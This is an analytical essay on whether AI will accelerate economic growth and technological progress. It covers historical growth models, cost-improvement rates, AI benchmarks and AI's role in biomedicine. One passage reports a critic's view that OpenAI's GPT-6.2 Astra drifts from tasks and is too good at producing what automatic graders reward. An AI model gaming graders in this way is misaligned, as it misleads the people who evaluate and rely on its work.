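Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, plausibly attributes the lag partly to the demographic transition, in which families had fewer children as countries became richer. More output therefore no longer produced more researchers by increasing the population. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers, which firms could buy with their profits, might restore this connection. But the forecast would then depend on AI replacing human labour, and extending the old curve to 2047 would add little to it.

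### A few large jumps

The economist Robin Hanson sees a few sudden changes where Roodman sees a continuous curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divides the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Growth is steady within each era and about a hundred times faster than in the era before.

The doubling times depend on how the model combines the eras. In a draft from May 2000, Hanson first treats the eras as separate economies growing side by side and adds them together. He then tries a formula he prefers, which lets one era merge gradually into the next.

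| Era | Doubling time of world output, eras added together | Doubling time, eras merging gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed era from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson then considers another jump of similar size. With his preferred formula, the economy would double about every two weeks. When he simply adds the eras together, the doubling time could range from about 18 days to four years. He bases these figures on only three or four earlier jumps, including one from the slow growth of animal brains to human hunting. In his final version, he describes the result as only weak evidence.

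His preferred formula hasn't predicted well either. If the industrial era had lasted through as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The formula also implies that growth in world output is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. But output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, slower growth than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

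### How good are the old figures?

Whether economic growth accelerated along a curve or in a few jumps depends on what happened before about 1500, when nobody measured world output. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of population estimates and calls the method behind all six "educated guess-work".

Incomes are even less certain. DeLong (1998) offers three series, which put average income in the year 1 at $109, $115 or $404. Most of the difference comes from how he allows for the better quality and greater variety of modern goods. Roodman takes his figures mainly from the historian Angus Maddison, who estimates that income fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000. DeLong's method gives a rise of about a fifth.

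Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed much of Europe, although historians think the surviving Europeans became richer. Such an assumption can build part of the pattern into the data.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concludes that the old figures provide almost no support for a smooth acceleration. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also finds the best of the newer archaeological data slightly at odds with a smooth curve. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a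 long-standing trend.

A commenter accepts much of the criticism but still defends the curve. On the standard figures, population grew faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but that acceleration could disappear if the estimate for the year 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5. The commenter argues that a smooth curve is still the better starting assumption because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate eras, and because growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data improve.

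Roodman had partly tested how bad data would affect his results. When he cut the oldest output figures by almost two thirds and later ones by progressively less, his median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. An error that runs steadily in one direction therefore changes the date little, but the test doesn't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, because an error in a single century could hide a jump or create a false one. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he agrees that accelerations may well come in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

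Garfinkel's criticism is convincing but limited. The data can't establish either a smooth curve over ten thousand years or Hanson's neat eras. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that the figures for foragers and early farmers are poor. But we don't need those figures to know that growth was far slower before recent centuries.

### Choosing a precedent

Even if Roodman's curve fit history perfectly, it would only weakly support the dominant-driver view. His formula uses only the size of the economy, so it would predict acceleration whether the next breakthrough came from AI, biology or something else. If growth has instead risen in jumps, it might jump again, as Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*. The more useful question would then be whether AI resembles the technologies that caused the earlier jumps.

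Electricity, the car and the computer didn't cause a lasting increase in economic growth. This favours the wave and normal-technology views, and it makes a small or temporary boost a sensible forecast if AI works as those technologies did. Farming and industry did cause a lasting increase, so the dominant-driver view remains possible. But these are only two cases, and both involved many technologies and social changes over a long time, so people living through them would have had trouble crediting a single invention.

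The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Hanson takes this as a weak sign that the shift to industry began with a change in how people produced and shared knowledge, and that the rest of the economy later caught up. If he is right, the closest precedent for AI that can do research is the rise of organised science, which did far more for growth than any single machine. AI that only gives existing researchers and workers a better tool would be more like the electric motor.

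## Is AI improving faster and more broadly than other technologies?

Growth statistics combine AI's effects with everything else that affects an economy, so they would be late to show a break with the past. The cost and performance of individual technologies should show it sooner. AI could stand out by improving faster than other technologies, or by improving at many unrelated kinds of work at once. Speed alone would not make it unique, because computer chips improved very fast for decades while US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year.

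### How fast technologies usually improve

People who expect AI to be exceptional often point out that it improves exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that exponential improvement is common, although Bill Gates once called it rare and thought computing had given people false expectations. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each, and used the earlier years to predict the later ones. The rule that costs change by a constant percentage each year predicted them nearly as well as any other rule they tried, for beer as well as for transistors. Computing hardware improved much faster than most of the other technologies but followed the same kind of curve.

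Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, did best. Under this rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and the total doubles every three years. The cost then falls by 20% every three years, just as it would if it depended only on time. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grows exponentially, so Wright's law and the rule based only on time give almost the same forecasts.

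The rules would give different forecasts for AI if the computing power used to train models stopped growing. Progress would continue if it depends only on time, but slow down if it depends on accumulated effort. The history of other technologies doesn't show which would happen, because so few of them ever stopped expanding.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly the costs of different technologies fell. Transistors became about 39% cheaper each year and DNA sequencing about 57% cheaper, but the costs of most chemicals fell by 12% a year or less. Solar module costs fell by about 10% a year from 1980. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013.

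These averages overstate how fast technology in general improves, because the study started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement. The 13 included crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, and coal cost about the same as in 1890.

Fast trends are also less steady. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical yearly fluctuation was about three quarters as large as the trend, and for DNA sequencing the two were almost equal. Much of the fall in sequencing costs came soon after 2007, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. Costs then fell more slowly, so a forecast based on the fastest years would have greatly overestimated later declines.

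In its simplest form, their formula for the error of a forecast is

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here *K* is the size of the yearly fluctuation, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data, with everything measured in logarithms. If a technology gets 39% cheaper each year and has five years of data, the best guess is that it will become 12 times cheaper over the next five years. But there is at least a one-in-three chance that the figure will be below 3 or above 43. The main measures of today's AI models go back only about five to seven years, so forecasts based on them also need wide margins.

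### Estimates for nearly every patented field

Most technologies have no long record of cost or performance, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015 to estimate how fast technologies improve. They sorted 97% of these patents into 1,757 fields, each defined by the overlap between a US patent class and an international one.

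For 30 technologies with measured records, they found that improvement was faster where patents were more *central*. A central patent lies on many of the chains of citations that connect earlier inventions to later ones. They used this relationship to estimate the rate in every other field:

estimated yearly improvement ≈ e^(6.22X − 4.97)

*X* is the average centrality of a field's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before a statistical correction, the estimated improvement rate is about 15% a year for a field at 0.5 and about 100% for a field at 0.8. Modest differences in citations therefore produce very large differences in the estimated rates.

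The average field improved by 19% a year, and only 201 of the 1,757 fields exceeded the 36.5% estimated for computer chips. All of the 20 fastest involved software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that rates in the study's published version ranged from 2% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information across several channels.

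On these estimates, biology has improved far more slowly than computing. Semiconductor devices improved by 43% a year and image analysis by 42%, compared with 13% for batteries and fuel cells and 7% for pharmaceuticals. Enzyme methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules improved by under 6% a year, the slowest rate among the 50 largest fields.

Biotechnology can look like one of the fastest-improving technologies if the measure is reading DNA, since sequencing became cheaper faster than transistors did, or one of the slowest if the measure is making medicines. This weakens the support that the ranking seems to give to the view that progress in biology will depend on AI. The estimates are also weakest for software and clinical medicine, the fields that matter most here, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in either.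 The ranking is plausible, but the exact rates for both fields are guesses from citation patterns, and the data end before large language models existed.

They suggest that central fields may improve quickly because they benefit from advances in other fields. This fits Suleyman and Bhaskar's idea that technologies in a wave speed one another up, although citation counts can't establish which technology helps the other more.

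The study also found that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. This is partly because the method adjusts for the size of patent classes, but some very large fields, such as pharmaceuticals, did improve slowly, and some tiny ones improved fast. If investors put more money into AI than into biotechnology, that reflects the returns they expect and is weak evidence that AI is improving faster.

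### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature.

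A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the change slightly earlier, in April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Based on both analyses, progress likely sped up around 2024. But the best score has risen at a steady rate since then, so the index shows no sign that progress is still accelerating.

It also can't reliably rank the leading models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, but its true score could plausibly be between 159 and 166. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7. The rise of more than 25 points since September 2024 is much larger than that uncertainty.

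METR uses a different measure, the *time horizon*. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using an expanded set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it grows about 17-fold in a year.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks, and it doesn't have the capacity to test every new model. Many of the tasks involve software. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, it used METR's time horizons, its own index and a combined mathematics score, among other measures. The evidence of a speed-up is therefore better for programming and mathematics than for work in general.

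One sign of how fast AI is improving is the difficulty of keeping tests hard enough. In July 2025, Epoch AI released the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 98%. Epoch had corrected errors in the problems between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain such a large gap. With scores now so close to 100%, the test can measure little further progress.

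### Comparing AI with other technologies

A time horizon that doubles every 89 days can't be compared directly with a solar module that gets 10% cheaper each year, because the first measures capability and the second measures price. Suppose a model has the same small chance, in every minute of work, of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. Halving that chance would double its time horizon, even if the model cost the same to run. A company could also cut its prices by 90% without changing the time horizon.

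Scores on the Epoch index are also hard to compare with costs, because a 14-point gain doesn't translate into a percentage improvement. The fairest comparison uses the price of a fixed level of performance, which is available for both AI and older technologies. The AI figure below comes from the fall in token prices that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, and the others come from Farmer and Lafond.

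| What the buyer gets | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 | Under 3 | −87% or more |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Hard disk storage | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% |

AI leads the table by a wide margin. It would still lead if the cost of running a model fell by only 67% a year (threefold), the lower rate implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote. The main weakness of the comparison is that AI's record is too short to include a bad decade, and most technologies have had three exceptional years at some point. Companies may also sell AI for less than it costs them.

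Token prices can be a misleading measure of what it costs to do a job with AI, because models differ in how much text they produce to finish it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. But on a test of professional assignments, OpenAI found that the new model scored higher at less than a third of the cost, a much larger saving than the drop in token price.

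Comparisons between companies are less trustworthy. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, but it ran Fable at the maximum setting and Astra at a lower one. The blogger thezvi ridicules that comparison in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but agrees that OpenAI's models usually reach a given score much more cheaply.

### Does one model improve at everything?

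Chips became useful in almost every industry, but engineers had to write separate software for accounting, X-ray machines and air traffic control. A general AI model might need much less of that work. If one new model were better at programming, law, biology and controlling robots, progress in AI would count as progress in all those fields. The view that AI drives the other technologies depends on this kind of breadth.

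The latest releases provide some evidence that AI is improving faster and more broadly than other technologies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports results from November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. The table compares them with GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier.

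| Kind of work | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | FrontierSWE v2 | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| Business processes | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Scientific research on a computer | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 68.1% | 74.6% |
| Controlling a simulated robot | RoboDojo | 29.8% | 64.9% |

Mythos achieved the scientific score and Fable achieved the others. Companies choose which results to publicise, so four gains out of four are less impressive than they look. The gains were also uneven, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better than both models on business processes.

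The robot result is the most surprising. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes a statement that Anthropic had never explicitly trained the model on some of the robot tasks. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 27.6%. If the result holds up elsewhere, skill at reading, coding and interpreting images carries over to physical control more than most people would have expected. Fable also beat most, but not all, of the systems engineers had built specifically to control robots.

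Some of AI's breadth comes from separate work on each field. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides and spreadsheets, and its version for lawyers outscored the general one on a legal test. This looks more like the older pattern, in which a general technology needs adapting to each use. AI still needs this adaptation, though it now seems to take much less effort than writing a new program did.

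#### Where progress lags

Robot arms are much easier to work with in simulation than in a factory, since nothing breaks when a simulated arm drops something, but real factories have begun to use AI-controlled robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If that means it sorted 96 of every 100 parts correctly, it would get 40 wrong in every thousand. Sorting parts is one of the more repetitive jobs in a factory, so we can't infer much from this result about how well robots would do at plumbing or nursing.

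OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of office work that uses real spreadsheets and reports. An employer who needed the right figure every time would have to check the answers, because they wouldn't know in advance which questions the model might get wrong.

thezvi describes a different weakness in the same model. It can solve extremely hard problems, yet it often misunderstands what the user wants and drifts away from the task. He also thinks it is too good at producing whatever an automatic grader will reward. This is one critic's judgement of one model, and he considers the problem a step backwards from earlier models. But it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that reliability deserves its own measure.

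Time horizons hide this problem because they are measured at a 50% success rate. If we again assume that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real models don't fail so evenly, and they can sometimes notice and correct their errors, so the true figure could be longer or shorter. The gap would still be wide, and for many jobs the length of task a model can complete reliably would matter more than the length it can complete half the time.

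In 2023 Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. He was roughly right about computer work that people can specify clearly and score. He was too optimistic if "performance" includes doing the work reliably, and AI is still further from human level in most physical work.

### When might general AI arrive?

Rapid and broad progress makes early dates for general AI more believable, but forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different things. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates from 2030 to 2035 for strong AGI, which has to match the best humans. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 could easily give a later date for strong AGI.

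The survey in which Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the intelligence explosion contains much later dates. They told respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. On a separate question, about when every *occupation* could be fully automated, the forecast did not reach an even chance until 2116.

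An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. The 69-year gap between the answers suggests that the researchers had no settled idea of when it would happen. The survey is also from 2023, before reasoning models, and its forecast of 2047 was already 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey the year before. These dates do little to establish a particular year, but they are good evidence that experts were unsure and had begun to expect general AI sooner.

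People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom thezvi quotes, has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some things and weak at others. A model that often misreads its instructions doesn't qualify if AGI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. But the dominant-driver view doesn't depend on the label, because a jagged system could still determine how fast other technologies advance if it were strong at the parts of research that hold them back.

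### Figures that would favour each view

AI's test scores, including records in mathematics, are unlikely to settle the argument, because people with any of the three views can accept that these scores will keep rising. How fast other technologies improve, measured for example by battery costs or the yield of new drugs, would be more informative. If AI were starting to drive other technologies, fields that had improved slowly for decades should improve faster, beginning with those that use AI heavily.

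Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough estimate of how long that would take to detect. Suppose a technology has become about 10% cheaper every year for thirty years, and AI then doubles that rate. The extra fall in cost would still be within the range of normal chance variation after three years, and would stand out clearly after about five. A researcher who looked at several such technologies together could detect the change earlier, provided they weren't all responding to something else, such as cheaper energy.

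The wave view would gain support if several technologies began improving faster at about the same time, but their gains were unrelated to how much each field used AI. One example would be a new DNA synthesis method that made engineered organisms much cheaper, especially if biologists developed it with little help from AI. The wave view would also gain support if the fall in AI prices slowed to about 40% a year, the rate at which chip prices fell, because AI would then look like the latest fast-improving computing technology.

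Strong evidence for the normal-technology view would be a capability index that kept rising by 14 points a year while the length of task AI could complete 99% of the time barely grew. The view would be hard to defend if reliability improved as quickly as the headline scores. Developers rarely publish 99% time horizons, which would take a very large number of trials to measure, but most employers would find them more useful than the 50% figure.

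## Is AI driving biomedicine or advancing beside it?

Suleyman and Bhaskar put synthetic biology beside AI at the centre of the coming wave, so the wave view and the dominant-driver view disagree most directly about biology and medicine. How much later a discovery would have come without AI is a better test of these views than whether biologists use AI, which doesn't settle the matter because they depend on computers and electricity too.

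*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the best-known argument that AI will determine how fast biomedicine advances. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he also runs a company that sells AI.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The system could operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run, though it would have no body.

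He doesn't expect such a system to solve everything at once. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks extra intelligence can run into similar shortages. He lists five things that could limit it:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
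- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a far cleverer machine would do only slightly better.
- *Human constraints.* These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- *Physical laws.* Computing, for example, requires a minimum amount of energy.

The first three limits matter most in biological research, and human constraints matter more once a drug reaches patients. Amodei thinks AI could get around some of these limits in time, for instance by developing cell tests to replace slower animal tests.

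He bases his optimism on an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include better microscopes, genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing chosen genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them, many could have been made years earlier, and many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Most also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

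He concludes that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into a single year, because some experiments would still have to follow others.

That the same people make several discoveries is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests, because a biologist who has made one gets more money and better students for the next. CRISPR is also a less clear case of a missed opportunity than it looks. Amodei points out that biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Some of that delay was probably a failure to make connections, but a cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had little evidence to work from. An important clue to what CRISPR does is that it contains fragments of viral DNA, which researchers reported in 2005, after others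 had sequenced enough viruses to compare it with.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects human imperfections and legal constraints to slow progress more than he thinks.

The forecast is also hard to test yet. Amodei (June 2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. The forecast period would then start in 2027 or 2028, so nobody could call the forecast wrong before the early 2030s. For now, the evidence comes from what weaker AI has contributed.

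### What recent advances owed to AI

AI contributed very little to three of the most important medical advances of recent years, which would probably have arrived at about the same time without it. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. It adapts a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Vaccines made from mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, followed decades of research that often had little support. GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, came from research on a gut hormone that began in the 1980s, and the first of them was a synthetic version of a hormone in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard.

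Amodei names CRISPR and mRNA vaccines among the discoveries he wants AI to multiply. People achieved these, his best examples of biological progress, largely without AI. That is consistent with his argument, since he is describing a future system.

AlphaFold is the clearest example of AI driving biomedicine. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold compares a chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, and the program combines many such clues to predict the whole shape. It has predicted 200 million structures, far faster than biologists could have found them by experiment, although it needed their earlier results for its training.

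A 2025 result in genome design also depended heavily on AI. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, used a model trained on DNA sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested roughly 300 designs, all based on a known family of phages, and 16 produced working viruses. People could hardly have matched that success rate by writing whole genomes by hand, but because only about 5% of the designs worked, the researchers still needed a laboratory to find out which ones did.

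General models are beginning to do some of this design work too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the proteins designed by two of its models worked, across 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. The share ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. These are the company's own figures, and protein designers had already studied many of the targets extensively.

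| Advance | Where it came from | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| CRISPR therapies | A bacterial defence against viruses | Little or nothing to the first therapy |
| mRNA vaccines | Decades of work on mRNA | Little |
| GLP-1 drugs | Research on a gut hormone | Little |
| AlphaFold | Structures that biologists had found by experiment | Nearly all of the prediction |
| Rentosertib, a lung drug | Data on gene activity in disease | Choice of target and design of the molecule |
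| Phage genomes | Natural DNA sequences | The designs themselves |

A field can also move from one group to the other. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR, which they developed without modern AI. According to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*, Doudna's team has since built a platform for designing new gene-editing enzymes and used it to make a DNA-cutting protein that doesn't exist in nature. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Doudna and colleagues also used machine learning to search natural proteins for new CRISPR enzymes.

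Both kinds of progress can happen in one institution. Collison's *Arc Discoveries* describes two results from the Arc Institute. One is Germinal, an AI method for designing antibodies that succeeds up to 22% of the time, so a laboratory might need to test only a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. The other is bridge editing, which can change stretches of up to a million DNA letters in human cells. Biologists again started from a natural system they found in bacteria, and if bridge editing becomes a standard tool, it will be a major advance of the kind Amodei describes.

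### Rentosertib's first trial in patients

AlphaFold helps researchers, but patients benefit only when someone turns a discovery into a treatment. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the first AI-designed drugs to show signs of working in a randomised trial. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs.

One AI system analysed biological data and proposed that a protein called TNIK was helping to cause the scarring. Another then generated molecules that might block it. The developers' account, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, puts the time from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug at about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives 3 to 5 years as the usual time. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical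 Development*, rightly advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry itself.

After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the company tested the drug on 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the researchers randomly assigned patients to four equal groups, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. The trial lasted 12 weeks, and everyone could continue standard treatment. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

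The main sign that the drug worked was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, it rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The difference is about 119 mL, and doctors usually consider a change of about 80 mL large enough to matter to a patient.

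This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. The headline figure also comes from the best of three doses, and the best result from several small groups tends to overstate the real effect. Twelve weeks is too short to learn whether patients live longer. The developers planned a second trial, of 60 patients in the United States. Only larger trials can establish whether the benefit is real.

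If those trials succeed, AI will deserve more credit than it would for improving a molecule aimed at a familiar target, because it also suggested the target. Researchers already knew about TNIK and might eventually have tried it for this disease, perhaps several years later. Those years matter to people with a deadly disease, but they are far fewer than the fifty or more that Amodei expects AI to save.

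### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a result that looked much closer to Amodei's idea of an AI biologist. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that scientists asked Claude for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. An agent noticed that the gene for one of the 20 was beside a series of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but not about the repeats or a neighbouring gene whose function is still unknown.

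Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Its laboratory put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found that they produced short pieces of RNA, as CRISPR repeats do. But the scientists had not shown that the supposed enzyme copied RNA into DNA, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They also don't know what the system does for the viruses that carry it. CRISPR was in roughly this state in the 1980s, when biologists had seen odd repeats and didn't know what they were for, but most such repeats don't lead to a discovery as important as CRISPR.

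Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says he first saw the enzymes in 2022. He had shared unpublished drafts with Claude while working on his doctorate. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

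In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre offers two explanations. Either his material somehow reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more likely, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work.

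A third possibility is that both groups found the system independently, as often happens in science. The public evidence doesn't show which of the three is correct. But if Mestre's dates are right, human biologists had found the system about four years before Claude did, so finding it did not require Claude. AI's contribution was speed, since Anthropic says such a search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

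The outside scientists quoted by Scripps News disagreed about how much that matters. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called it "a real shift" that the system had to judge for itself what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and considered AI better at searching through large amounts of information than at making imaginative breakthroughs. Amodei's argument depends less on imagination than this objection implies, because he thinks many major discoveries could come from noticing connections in what biologists already know.

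Yuval Elani of Imperial College London raised a more serious problem for Amodei. Research requires fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct, and from what Elani has seen, robots aren't close to being able to do them.

### Laboratory skill and the trial of novices

Until robots can do that work, AI needs people to do it. One trial has measured how much AI helps people with hardly any laboratory experience. It was meant to study misuse, because of the worry Suleyman raised that a single person might soon be able to do enormous damage with biology.

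In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

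Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of the other tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

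So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. The models are now more than a year old, and the two newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last few weeks. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

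It is even weaker evidence of how much AI helps professional biologists, who can tell when a model recommends the wrong ingredient. But it does show that a model with a high score on a biology test may help very little in the lab.

### From a candidate drug to an approved one

New drugs also need years of trials in patients. The drug industry has become worse at turning research money into medicines, even as its tools have improved. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

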